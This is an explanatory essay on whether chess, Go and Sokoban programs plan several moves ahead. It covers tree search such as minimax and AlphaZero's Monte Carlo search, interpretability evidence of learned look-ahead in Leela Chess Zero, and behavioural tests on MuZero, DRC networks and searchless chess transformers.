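# Do game-playing programs plan several moves ahead?

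## What would count as a planned sequence of moves

Game-playing programs choose moves in board games and puzzles such as chess, Go, Hex and Sokoban. In the classic design, described in Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020), a search function generates positions that could arise later in the game, and an evaluation function scores how good each one is. Plaat traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, and Deep Blue still used it to beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Neural networks now do much of the evaluation, and some play strong chess with no search function at all. Programs with and without search make moves whose benefit appears only several turns later, and people who watch the games tend to call such moves part of a plan. Deciding whether the program itself contains a plan requires some agreement on what a plan inside a program would be.

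### A knight sacrifice on g6

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its work with a chess puzzle in which White's only winning move is knight to g6, where a pawn can take it. Black's king is in the corner on h8. The knight gives check, White's queen covers g8 so the king cannot step aside, and Black's only legal reply is to capture the knight with the pawn. The capture moves that pawn off the h-file, the column in front of the king, so White's rook can move from d4 to h4 and give checkmate.

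One turn by one player is a half-move, so this combination lasts three half-moves. Papers on chess networks usually call each half-move a "move", so their "third move" is the rook move, White's second turn. A position's principal variation is the best line of play for both sides from that position. Here it is knight to g6, pawn takes knight, rook to h4.

The network that Jenner and colleagues studied never outputs this line. It receives each position separately and chooses a move for that position alone. Once the pawn has captured the knight, the rook move is immediate mate, and a fairly weak program would find it. The dispute is therefore entirely about whether the mate influenced the choice to give up the knight or just happened to be available afterwards. A spectator would see the same three half-moves in either case.

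### Four explanations of the sacrifice

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before and passes on new numbers, called activations. Training adjusts the weights in that arithmetic, often many millions of them, until the outputs are good. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. A policy network outputs a probability for each legal move, and a value network estimates how the game will end. In Leela Chess Zero, the open-source engine that Jenner and colleagues examined, the two networks share 15 layers and separate only at the end.

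The full Leela engine uses its network to guide a search. Jenner and colleagues removed the search and used one forward pass of the network per move. A bot that plays this way on the website Lichess has reached ratings above 2600, below the best humans but far above most amateurs. The network can therefore play well without a search function, and a move like the knight sacrifice still has at least four possible explanations.

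Tree search is one way a program can plan a sequence of moves. For example, an explicit procedure generates the position after a knight move, then the position after a pawn capture, then the checkmate, and the program uses that result to choose its current move.

Another is look-ahead within a forward pass. Some of the network's activations represent a specific later move, rook to h4, and the network uses them in selecting the knight move. Nothing outside the network generates any positions.

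The program may instead have recognised a multi-move pattern, a configuration it has learned to associate with a good sequence of moves, without working the sequence out. Here the configuration would be something like a king in the corner, g8 covered, a rook with access to the h-file and a knight within reach of g6. Experienced human players find combinations of this kind at a glance in much the same way.

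The network may instead have chosen the knight move for reasons unrelated to the mate. The move gives check and puts a piece beside the enemy king, and a network might score such moves highly because they often turn out well. Jenner and colleagues mention knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. A network could learn to favour forks purely from how they look on the board.

Moving one piece so that the mate fails makes it possible to tell these explanations apart, at least partly. Suppose a black piece now guards h4 and can capture the rook. It might be a kind of defender that is very common in the training games, or an unusual one, such as a black bishop on White's back rank at e1, with a clear diagonal to h4.

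| Explanation | Familiar defence | Odd defence |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Drops the sacrifice | Drops it, provided the search gets as far as the capture on h4 |
| Look-ahead in a forward pass | Drops it | Usually drops it, within the network's depth |
| Multi-move pattern | Drops it, if training included enough such cases | Tends to go on playing it |
| Reasons unrelated to the mate | Goes on playing it, unless the shifted piece happens to affect those reasons | The same |

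The experiment is unnecessary for a tree search, because the program generated those positions explicitly and a programmer can print them out. For a bare network, the experiment is most useful as evidence against the idea that the mate was irrelevant. Jenner and colleagues reason that a shallow rule of thumb should mostly ignore a small change on a distant square, even when that change ruins the best move. Distinguishing look-ahead from a well-trained pattern is much harder. A network trained on a thousand positions with h4 guarded will abandon the sacrifice just as a network with look-ahead would, and the two will behave differently only against defences that training did not cover. Those defences are hard to identify when a network has been trained on an enormous number of games.

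A program may also mix these methods. Jenner and colleagues do not argue that Leela uses look-ahead in every position. They picked tactically complicated puzzles because look-ahead seemed most likely there.

### Look-ahead is a weaker claim than planning

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. To count as planning, a program must form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does. Bush and colleagues adopted this definition because they were studying a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Older definitions assumed that the program consults an explicit model of its world, which this network lacks. The new definition does not specify how the program makes its predictions,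 so a learned process inside a network can qualify, as can the hand-written search of AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and shogi. It covers only planning at the moment of choice, which excludes a program that practised on simulated games during training and now just reacts.

In the g6 puzzle, the program forms a plan if something in it represents the knight move together with what comes after it. It evaluates the plan if it registers the final position as a win for White, and would register something worse if a black piece guarded h4. The plan influences the program's choice if this evaluation makes the knight move more or less likely.

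Look-ahead requires less than planning. The program must represent a specific future move, and that representation must affect its present choice, but the program need not have evaluated where the line of moves leads. For example, training could link "rook to h4" and "knight to g6" so closely in a network that activity for one raises activity for the other, without the network ever assessing the resulting position. That would be look-ahead, but it would fail the test of Bush and colleagues. They note that the chess work found evidence of look-ahead and did not investigate a wider capacity to plan.

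Jenner and colleagues are just as careful about the word "search", which they reserve for comparing several lines of play. Their experiments follow a single line. A follow-up paper, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), reports signs that the same network considers more than one. Comparing lines is also not quite the same as planning. A program that works out one line, evaluates it as bad and falls back on a safe move has not compared lines, but it arguably plans under the wording of Bush and colleagues.

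Even when a program looks ahead, the direction of its reasoning can remain unknown. In the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner described two procedures that his team's evidence does not distinguish. The network might start from an attractive future checkmate and choose the move that prepares it, much as a player might spot a mate on h4 and then look for a way to get a pawn out of the way. Or it might consider the moves available now, find a good follow-up to each, and use the follow-ups to score them, which is close to what a textbook search does.

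### The queen that comes out early

Judging only by a program's play is risky, as a story from the philosopher Daniel Dennett shows. The designer of one chess program complained to him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The complaint was accurate and useful, since an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But the rival program contained no statement, in any form, that the queen should come out early.

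*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes ways a chess program could keep bringing its queen out early without having the goal of doing so. In one case, the program considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. Its scoring rewards aggression because the programmer had the later stages of the game in mind. Few early moves are aggressive, so the program keeps reaching the queen too soon. In another case, the program has poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect the knights, so the program brings it out. Cummins observes that the opponent, if anyone, has the goal of drawing out the queen in that case.

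Cummins also considers a program directly instructed to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. He does not say that the program *believes* it should. The program executes the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing anything about stretching. Cummins requires a belief or piece of knowledge to be a representation that exists while the program runs, can serve as a premise in reasoning, and can be overturned by evidence. He agrees with Dennett that it is often useful to describe programs in terms of beliefs that they do not represent anywhere. But he objects to stopping at that description, because the same description can cover causes that have little in common.

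The case of the exploited tactics applies best to sequences of moves. Much of the order in the g6 combination comes from the position, because Black has only one legal reply and White then has an obvious mate. A program that chose each move separately would play the same moves, and an observer would credit it with a plan three half-moves long. That description might even predict the program's next few games quite well, but the observer would learn little from it about what happened in the forward pass that produced the knight move.

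### Probes, patching and ablation

Researchers who want to know what happened there have three main tools.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a given piece of information from a network's activations. To build one for the g6 type of puzzle, a researcher runs the network on thousands of positions, records the activations at some layer, and labels each record with the square where White's move after next will land. The researcher trains the probe on most of the records and tests it on the rest. If it predicts the square well, the activations contain information about that future move.

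A probe's success is weaker evidence than it may sound. A probe with enough capacity can work out the answer from a description of the board, so researchers need a baseline. Jenner and colleagues trained the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights, and Bush and colleagues gave theirs the raw board. A more serious problem is that a network can hold information that it never uses in choosing a move. In what may be an example, Cruz reports that probes can recover the opponent's coming moves from Leela's activations, but that causal tests gave no conclusive evidence that this information affects Leela's choice. Jenner told Filan that he would have found the chess results suggestive but very hard to interpret if he had only had the probe.

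Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations to choose a move. The researcher runs the network on the original puzzle and on a "corrupted" copy with one small change. The researcher then runs the original again, overwriting one part of the activations, such as those for the square h4 at the tenth layer, with the values from the corrupted copy and letting the rest of the computation proceed as normal. If the network's probability for the knight move falls sharply, the choice depended on something in the overwritten part. Papers usually give the size of the effect as a fall in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. If that probability starts at 50 percent, a fall of 1 lowers it to about 27 percent and a fall of 2 lowers it to about 12 percent.

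If the corrupted copy differs from the original in many ways, almost every activation differs too, and the test cannot show which ones matter. Jenner and colleagues automated the choice of copy. For each puzzle they tried up to a few hundred changes, each of which added a pawn, removed one, or moved some other piece to an empty square. They kept changes that pushed Leela's probability for the original best move below 10 percent but barely affected the output of a much smaller and weaker chess network, which they expected to react to any obvious change. In the g6 puzzle the altered square is h6, between the rook's destination and the king, so a piece there blocks the mate.

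*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), a blog post on these experiments, points out that the direction of the patch also matters. Putting corrupted values into the original run tests whether a component was necessary, while putting original values into the corrupted run tests whether it was sufficient to restore the right move. Both directions tend to miss information that the network spreads over many components, since each patch then has only a small effect. A large effect from patching h4 shows that something stored there matters, but not what it is. A network that only matches patterns also has to track whether a rook can land safely on h4, so overwriting the values stored there would hurt its play too.

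Ablation is a blunter method, in which the researcher removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero, and sees what gets worse. The component can be large or tiny. In Leela, where each square of the board has its own activations, it can be the single number that governs how much information flows from h4 to g6 in one part of one layer. Ablation is good at locating a pathway because it can target something this small. But zeroing a component puts the network into states that did not occur in training, and its play may suffer for reasons unrelated to the pathway, so researchers need to compare the result with ablations of similar size elsewhere. Jenner described to Filan a case that failed this kind of comparison. Subtracting the direction that a probe had picked out from Leela's activations often made it play worse, but so did other, arbitrary changes to the activations.

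Disrupting a network's play is easier than steering it, so a more demanding test is to write a different future move into the activations and check whether the program then acts on it. Jenner said in the same interview that his team had no result of this kind for chess. Bush and colleagues ran such a test on their Sokoban network, writing in a longer route than the one it would normally take.

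## What plan a tree search contains

A tree search generates future moves explicitly, so finding them requires no probes or patches. How the program builds the tree determines what kind of plan those moves form and how reliable the later steps are.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Minimax is the older of the two main methods. The program generates all its legal moves, all the replies to each, and so on to some depth, and scores the final positions. It then works backwards, giving each position the highest score among the available moves if it is White's turn and the lowest if it is Black's, because the method assumes that each side plays its best move. In the g6 puzzle, the checkmate scores +1, a win for White. Black's reply to the knight move is forced, so the knight move also scores +1, even though the position in between looks bad for White, who is a knight down.

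The number of positions makes the search difficult. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts the number of legal moves in a position at about 35 for chess and 250 for Go. At 35 moves per position, six half-moves of chess make 35⁶ sequences, or about 1.8 billion.

Alpha-beta pruning removes much of this work without changing the result. Suppose the program has found that one move guarantees White at least 0.1, then starts on a second move and finds a reply that holds White to −0.3. It can abandon the second move there, since Black's remaining replies could only lower that score further. If the program looks at the best moves first, it needs to score fewer than 100,000 final positions instead of 1.8 billion. Chess engines also use many shortcuts that are less rigorous, searching promising lines more deeply and cutting others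 short.

Minimax programmers insisted on trying every move because, as Plaat explains, a move that looks harmless can lead to an attack many moves later. Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, deliberately leaves some moves out. It worked much better than minimax in Go, and AlphaZero later used it for chess as well.

### How AlphaZero searches

AlphaZero builds its tree one visit at a time. A visit begins at the current position and moves down the tree, choosing at each position the move with the largest value of

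Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of all earlier visits through that move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the prior, the probability that the policy network gave the move before any search. N is the number of visits to the position so far, n is the number of those visits that went through the move, and c sets the weight of the second term. That term is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks each time the search tries the move and grows slowly as the search tries other moves. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) and *AlphaViT* (2024) both keep c constant in their versions of the algorithm. In AlphaZero, c rises slowly as visits accumulate, following a logarithmic formula that *Chess AI* (2021) reproduces.

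Selection continues until the visit reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The program adds that position to the tree (expansion) and runs the network on it once. The network returns priors for the moves from that position and an estimate of the game's outcome (evaluation). The program then goes back along the path, adds one to each move's visit count and updates its average with the new estimate (backup). It reverses the estimate's sign at the opponent's turns, so the same formula picks moves that are good for whichever side is to play. When the visits run out, the program plays the most visited move from the current position.

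### A sacrifice with a low prior

Suppose White is choosing between a quiet move and a sacrifice in a position like the g6 puzzle. The policy network gives the quiet move a prior of 0.9 and the sacrifice 0.1. Every evaluation after the quiet move is 0.1, slightly in White's favour. The sacrifice starts with an average of 0 because it has no visits, and its first evaluation will be −0.2. Let c be 1.5.

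The first eleven visits go to the quiet move. After ten of them, its total is 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.9 × √10 / 11, or 0.488, and the sacrifice's total is 1.5 × 0.1 × √10, or 0.474. After the eleventh, the sacrifice has the higher total, so it gets the twelfth visit. That visit returns −0.2, and the next 33 visits go to the quiet move.

The sacrifice gets its second visit after 45 visits. This one goes a half-move further, to the position after the pawn has captured the knight. Suppose the network also scores this position at −0.2, but ranks the rook move first among White's options. The third visit comes after 82 and reaches the rook move. That is checkmate, so the program takes the score of +1 from the rules instead of the network.

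| Visits so far | Quiet move: visits, average, total | Sacrifice: visits, average, total | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10, 0.10, 0.488 | 0, 0.00, 0.474 | Quiet move |
| 11 | 11, 0.10, 0.473 | 0, 0.00, 0.497 | Sacrifice, scored −0.2 |
| 45 | 44, 0.10, 0.301 | 1, −0.20, 0.303 | Sacrifice, scored −0.2 |
| 82 | 80, 0.10, 0.251 | 2, −0.20, 0.253 | Sacrifice, reaches mate |
| 83 | 80, 0.10, 0.252 | 3, 0.20, 0.542 | Sacrifice |
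| 160 | 80, 0.10, 0.311 | 80, 0.97, 0.993 | Sacrifice |

The mate raises the sacrifice's average to (−0.2 − 0.2 + 1) / 3 = 0.2, already higher than the quiet move's. If every later visit follows the same line to mate (a real search would stray a little), the quiet move gets no more visits for a long time, but the sacrifice doesn't draw level on visits until the 160th. A program that stopped at 100 visits would have found a forced mate but still played the quiet move, because that move had 80 visits and the sacrifice had 20. At 800 visits, the number AlphaZero used for each move of its training games, the sacrifice leads by 720 to 80.

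If a black piece guarded h4, later visits would include the capture of the rook, and the sacrifice's average value would stay low. So in this position, the program chooses the sacrifice because it leads to mate.

The result also depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 0.01 for the sacrifice and 0.99 for the quiet move, the search first visits the sacrifice after 191 visits and again after almost 2,000, so a search of 800 visits never reaches the mate. A low prior from the network can therefore keep a good plan out of the tree. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the current position so that the search occasionally tries unlikely moves.

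### Training the network on the search

The visit counts have a second use, described by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays games against itself, searching before each move. For every position it saves the share of visits that each move received, written π, and when the game is over it adds the result, z. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

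(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a penalty on large weights. In this formula v is the network's estimate of the outcome and p is its list of move probabilities. The first part pulls the value estimate towards what happened in the game, and the second pulls the priors towards the visit shares. The next games use the adjusted network.

In the example, the search turns priors of 0.9 and 0.1 into visit shares of 0.1 and 0.9. The second part of the formula is about 2.08 with the old priors and would fall to 0.33 if they matched the search exactly, so training shifts the priors strongly towards the sacrifice. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) calls the search a policy improvement operator because it concentrates visits on the moves with the highest averages, and the network learns to start from those visit shares. There is less information to train the value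 estimate, because each position has its own visit shares but all the positions in a game share one result.

Training in this loop rewards a network for giving the sacrifice a probability of 0.9, however it computes that number. A bare network like those in the previous section can therefore be trained on search results without learning to look ahead itself.

### Conditional replies without commitment

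A tree search counts as planning under the definition that Bush and colleagues use, but it produces more than a single sequence of moves. The tree contains an answer to each of several replies the opponent might make, and the principal variation is only its most visited path.

Silver, Huang and colleagues published a principal variation from an informal game between AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, and the European champion Fan Hui. The game left this variation after one half-move because Fan Hui played a different reply, though in his commentary after the game he said he preferred the predicted one. This did not hurt AlphaGo, because it searched again from the new position.

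Programs normally run a new search every turn, but many keep the part of the old tree below the moves just played, with its visit counts and averages. New visits can outweigh this earlier evidence. If the opponent plays a reply that the search had barely examined, there is almost nothing to keep. The far end of a principal variation also rests on few visits. If about half the visits go to the favourite move at each step, only about three of 800 visits remain after eight half-moves, so moves that far ahead are closer to first guesses than to plans.

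The tree contains moves and numbers, but no goal such as "get the king to the queenside". Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, gave an endgame where this causes trouble. White can win by walking the king round through a3 to attack two undefended pawns. The programs of the time, looking five half-moves ahead, would move the king to the centre because their evaluation rewarded a central king. Once it reached the square they rated best, they could only move it back and forth. Berliner proposed a separate strategic module that would choose a destination for the king and look for a path to it, ignoring Black's replies at first.

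A modern program might win this endgame without such a module. If its value network scores each step of the king's walk slightly higher than the last, the evaluation will guide the king to its destination, and a spectator will say that White planned to infiltrate on the queenside. Likewise, a search treats three connected pawns as three separate pawns, each with its own legal moves, so any sense that they form a unit has to come from the evaluation.

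### Programs that stored plans and groups

Some early programs did store these things explicitly. PARADISE, described in Wilkins's *Using Plans in Chess* (1979), looked for the best move in sharp middlegame positions. It held a large body of chess knowledge as production rules, each pairing a condition with a conclusion to draw when the condition holds. It used these rules to analyze the current position and form plans, which then directed a search of only tens of positions, with no limit on depth. The search found combinations as deep as 19 half-moves.

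That was very deep for the period. Berliner had used a combination of the same length, a queen sacrifice and nine further White moves ending in mate, to show what ordinary programs could not do. A former world champion had played it while facing 20 opponents at once. A program that tried ten moves in every position could search only about five half-moves ahead, far short of the mate that justified giving up the queen.

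Berliner's own program, CAPS-II, also relied on stored concepts. It described the bad consequences it found in its tree and used these descriptions to look for moves that would remove their cause. It regularly searched ten half-moves deep, but it failed to solve problems that a shallow search of every move would have solved, and it played whole games poorly. A program that considers only the moves its concepts suggest will overlook a good move that none of them covers.

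CHUNKER, by Murray Campbell and Berliner, played a class of endings with only kings and pawns. It divided positions into "chunks", sets of pawns, with or without a king, that it could treat more or less independently of the rest of the board. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Chunker* page, its libraries listed the possible arrangements of each type of chunk, with values for a fixed set of properties. The program combined these values to judge whole positions and to pick moves that led towards favourable ones. Campbell and Berliner estimated that the best ordinary programs would have to search 45 half-moves deep, for some 10¹³ years, to solve the hardest problem in this domain. CHUNKER solved it in one minute with a search of 18 half-moves. It also found two mistakes in a literature some 300 years old.

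CHUNKER specialised in the Szén position, in which each side has a king and three connected pawns, on opposite wings. It stored each group of pawns in a library, where anyone can look it up. Regular Stockfish has no such library, but a July 2016 forum post linked from the Wiki page reports that it solved the position in 15 seconds. Stockfish finds its moves by searching a very large number of positions and evaluating each one. Playing such an ending correctly therefore doesn't show that a program represents the pawns as a group.

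### The horizon effect

A search that stops before the end of the game relies on its evaluation of the position where it stops. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named the resulting errors the horizon effect. Most programs already tried to avoid scoring a position in the middle of an exchange of pieces by adding a quiescence search, which follows captures until the position is quiet. This could still miss other kinds of threats.

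In one of the thesis's examples, a black pawn attacks a white bishop and the program searches three half-moves ahead. The search finds that if the bishop retreats to b3, another pawn advances and traps it. So the program first pushes a pawn to attack a black knight. Black captures that pawn, the bishop retreats, and the three half-moves are used up. The trapping move is now just past the horizon, and the quiescence search misses it too because it is not a capture. The program therefore scores the position as if it had saved the bishop and lost only a pawn. On the next turn the threat is back, and the program gives up something else to postpone it. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and ruin a won game. An observer might mistake each of these moves for part of a counterattack.

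Berliner also described a positive form, in which a program takes an advantage too early. White has a pawn close to promotion and can force it through to become a queen by first making two bishop moves. A search of three half-moves is too short to find this. It does find that pushing the pawn at once forces Black to give up a knight for it, so the program takes the knight and then has to give mate with a bishop and a knight, which is much harder.

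Monte Carlo tree search has no single horizon, because it searches the lines it visits often more deeply than the others. But each line ends in an estimate, so a horizon effect can still occur. The two scores of −0.2 in the worked example are a small example of this effect, which lasts until the third visit reaches the mate.

### Traps that sampling misses

Averaging also makes the search slow to register a decisive line. Minimax would have raised the sacrifice's value to +1 as soon as it found the mate, while the Monte Carlo average rose only to 0.2. The delay is harmless when the line is forced and later visits repeat it, but it is dangerous when a good-looking move has one refutation among thirty ordinary replies, because those replies dominate the average until the search settles on the refutation.

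Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied this with UCT, an earlier form of Monte Carlo tree search without a neural network. They defined a level-*k* trap as a position, entered by a bad move, from which the opponent can force a win within *k* half-moves. Black entered a level-3 trap by allowing the g6 combination. Such traps are common in chess. In a sample of 200 grandmaster games, the player to move could enter a trap of level 5 or below in about 12 percent of the positions reached after 47 half-moves. Traps are unlikely in Go because territory across the whole board decides the result and games rarely end abruptly.

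A move into a trap should score close to −1. Given as much computation as minimax needed to find the trap, UCT scored one move into a level-5 trap at −0.066 and its own preferred move at −0.056, so it barely distinguished a lost game from the best move available. To test whether UCT had visited the trap too seldom, Ramanujan and colleagues started the search inside the trap and allowed up to ten times the computation. UCT then identified the level-3 trap quickly, but its scores for deeper traps mostly stayed above −0.15, although some runs did find the level-7 win. Shallow search does not explain the failure, because with a level-5 trap on the board, UCT spent nearly 70 percent of its time on positions deeper than the win it missed.

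These results do not carry over directly to AlphaZero, whose network can steer the search towards a refutation or rate a position as lost without searching further. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and lost none, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. A search that kept falling into shallow traps would probably not have done so well. But the protection comes from the network, and the search may not correct the network's mistakes, as people showed when they beat superhuman Go programs using circular groups of stones.

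### Searching in a learned model

Minimax programs and AlphaZero generate future positions from the rules, so the positions are correct even if their scores are not. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, searches without using the rules to generate those positions. One network turns the current position into a set of numbers called a hidden state, and another predicts the next hidden state from the present one and a move. The tree consists of these predictions, and errors can build up as it gets deeper.

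*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) decoded MuZero's hidden states back into images of the board or screen. The study compared states predicted from the start of a game, states predicted from five steps earlier, and the real positions. In board games, the decoded positions contained several mistakes after long predictions but stayed close to the real course of play, so the model had largely learned the rules. Errors generally grew with depth. In some tests, decoding became much worse beyond five steps, perhaps because MuZero predicts only five steps ahead during training.

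Limited depth is one source of error, and an inaccurate model is another. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) tested the program on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and on the video game Breakout. The model became less accurate the more a sequence of actions differed from those MuZero had chosen while gathering its training data. Given enough visits, search improved on the policy network's own choices in two of the control tasks. But when the researchers replaced the policy network's priors with equal ones, so that the priors no longer guided the search, performance generally suffered more with the learned model than with the true one. The priors apparently keep the search among actions that the model predicts well. If the same holds in chess, such a program would give an unusual sacrifice few visits and predict what follows it less reliably.

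## What tests of play can show

A network that plays without searching produces no search tree to inspect, so researchers began by studying behaviour. They varied the time a program had, the positions it faced or the parts it could use, and compared its moves or scores without examining its internal calculations. Researchers can check these tests by running them on programs that do search, where the answer is already known.

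### Sokoban and the DRC network

Sokoban takes place on a grid of floor and wall squares, with some boxes and an equal number of targets. The player moves one square up, down, left or right, and walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The level is complete when every box is on a target. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and if that corner is not a target, the level is lost. An early push can also block a route that another box will need twenty steps later.

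Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on this puzzle. It has three recurrent layers, each with a memory that carries over from one step of the game to the next. Each memory is laid out like the board, and small filters update every square from the squares around it. The network runs through its three layers three times before each action, which makes nine layers of computation in sequence. Papers call each run-through a tick. The DRC has no explicit model of the game and no built-in component for generating future positions. It learned from rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels, with a small penalty for every step.

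Guez and colleagues asked whether the network behaved like a planner, and deliberately left its inner workings aside. They expected a planner to cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from fairly little data and make good use of extra time.

After a billion steps of training on 900,000 levels, the DRC solved 99 percent of unfamiliar test levels. A large network without memory solved 96 percent, failing four times as often, and a network designed around explicit forward simulation solved 84 percent. The training levels all had four boxes, but the DRC's success rate fell by only 3.5 percentage points on levels with seven. It also needed less data to generalise than a smaller DRC with one layer and one tick. With 10,000 training levels, the larger DRC did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while the smaller one did 33.5 points worse.

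Guez and colleagues reason that a simple learned function should struggle with so many possible layouts, whereas a planner can work each one out as it comes. But a DRC's filters apply the same rule at every square, so what it learns in one part of the board carries over to the rest. This would help with new layouts and extra boxes whether or not the network plans. Shared filters can't be the whole explanation, since the smaller DRC has the same kind and generalised much worse. Still, the larger network's advantage could just as easily come from better rules of thumb as from planning.

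### Extra thinking time

Guez and colleagues tested whether the network could use extra time by holding the player still for up to ten steps, called "thinking steps", at the start of a level while the network kept running. On medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker DRC had failed to solve in ten attempts, the success rate rose by about five percentage points. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, showed no such gain.

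Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and examined the effect more closely in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7 percentage points, but using more than 16 lowered it slightly. Levels with long solutions benefited most. In levels that the network solved only with the six extra steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early without them. The extra time apparently prevents premature pushes that make the rest of the level impossible.

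The DRC also gains time without help. Early in a level, the player sometimes walks in a circle and returns to its starting square without touching a box, even though every step costs reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of them beginning within the first five steps. Several experiments suggest that the delay is useful to the network:

- Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the early cycles.
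- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the player went on to follow its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels.
- When they retrained the network with a "wait" action that cost less than moving, it waited in place of many of the circling steps.

However, the player also circles once a level has become unsolvable, and continues until time runs out. A spectator could easily mistake this for more deliberation.

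These results don't show what the network computes while the player walks in circles. It probably isn't running anything like A*, a standard search algorithm that Taufeeque and colleagues used to find the shortest solutions. The number of positions A* had to examine in a level did not correlate with the thinking time the network needed. The network might be improving a plan, or it might just be filling its memory, which holds nothing about the level at the start, so that its learned rules have more information to use.

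### Taking the search out of MuZero

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) took MuZero, a program that certainly searches, and removed its search piece by piece. As in AlphaZero, MuZero's Monte Carlo tree search supplies the policy network's training targets and selects the moves, both in practice games and in play after training.

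The tests covered eight tasks: Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, three video games and three problems that involve controlling a simulated body. In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained network and 100 is the score of the full program.

| Where MuZero used its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (training targets came from looking one step ahead) | 46.7 |
| Training targets only | 68.5 |
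| Moves in practice games only | 66.7 |
| Both uses in training | 90.3 |
| Both uses in training, and moves in play | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. Searching during play made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the program has to swing up a jointed pendulum. In Sokoban it added little. Even in training, the search could often be shallow. Trees only two steps deep gave reasonable results in both Sokoban and Go. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular tests of planning, including Sokoban, may not require much sophisticated reasoning.

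The policy network scored 90.3 when it played without search, but it may only have learned which moves a search tends to favour, so the score does not show that it learned to look ahead.

The study also found that extra computation can make a planning program worse. On seven of the tasks, Hamrick and colleagues gave the trained program 625 visits per move, many more than in training, and its median score fell 4.7 points below normal. They then replaced Monte Carlo tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn without guidance from the policy network. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the true rules of the game. The new search kept reaching positions that the policy network would rarely have led to, and the value network apparently scored those positions unreliably.

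### Grandmaster chess without a search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to compress a chess engine's search into a network. They had the engine Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position from 10 million Lichess games, estimating the chance of winning after that move. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. The program plays the legal move that the network scores highest. It generates no future positions during play, although Stockfish did so to produce the estimates used in training.

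The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the gap: people resign in lost positions where a program would play on, the ratings of the two groups may not be comparable, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

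The network was also tested on 10,000 puzzles, each counted as solved only if every move matched the solution. It solved 95.4 percent, almost the same as AlphaZero with 400 visits per move (95.6 percent). AlphaZero's policy network alone solved 56.1 percent. Only 1.33 percent of the starting positions had appeared in training, so the network can't have memorised most of the answers. Learned multi-move patterns could still account for the result.

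Ruoss and colleagues compared smaller transformers of equal size but different numbers of layers. Puzzle accuracy rose from 54.7 percent with two layers to 81.3 percent with 16, but did not improve further with 32. They note that a transformer might carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers. Extra layers can also help a network recognize more elaborate patterns, so the improvement could come from either search or pattern recognition.

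The network's play in won positions looks less like planning. Its training data scored every forced mate at 100 percent, so training did not favour quick mates over slow ones. In one game, a smaller version passed over a mate in three and began a mate in five. It might have switched to a different mate on the next turn, because it has no record of its earlier choices. As a result, some overwhelming positions ended in draws. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose the move whenever the network's top five moves all scored above 99 percent and Stockfish also rated them as winning. This reintroduced some search, but only when the game was practically decided.

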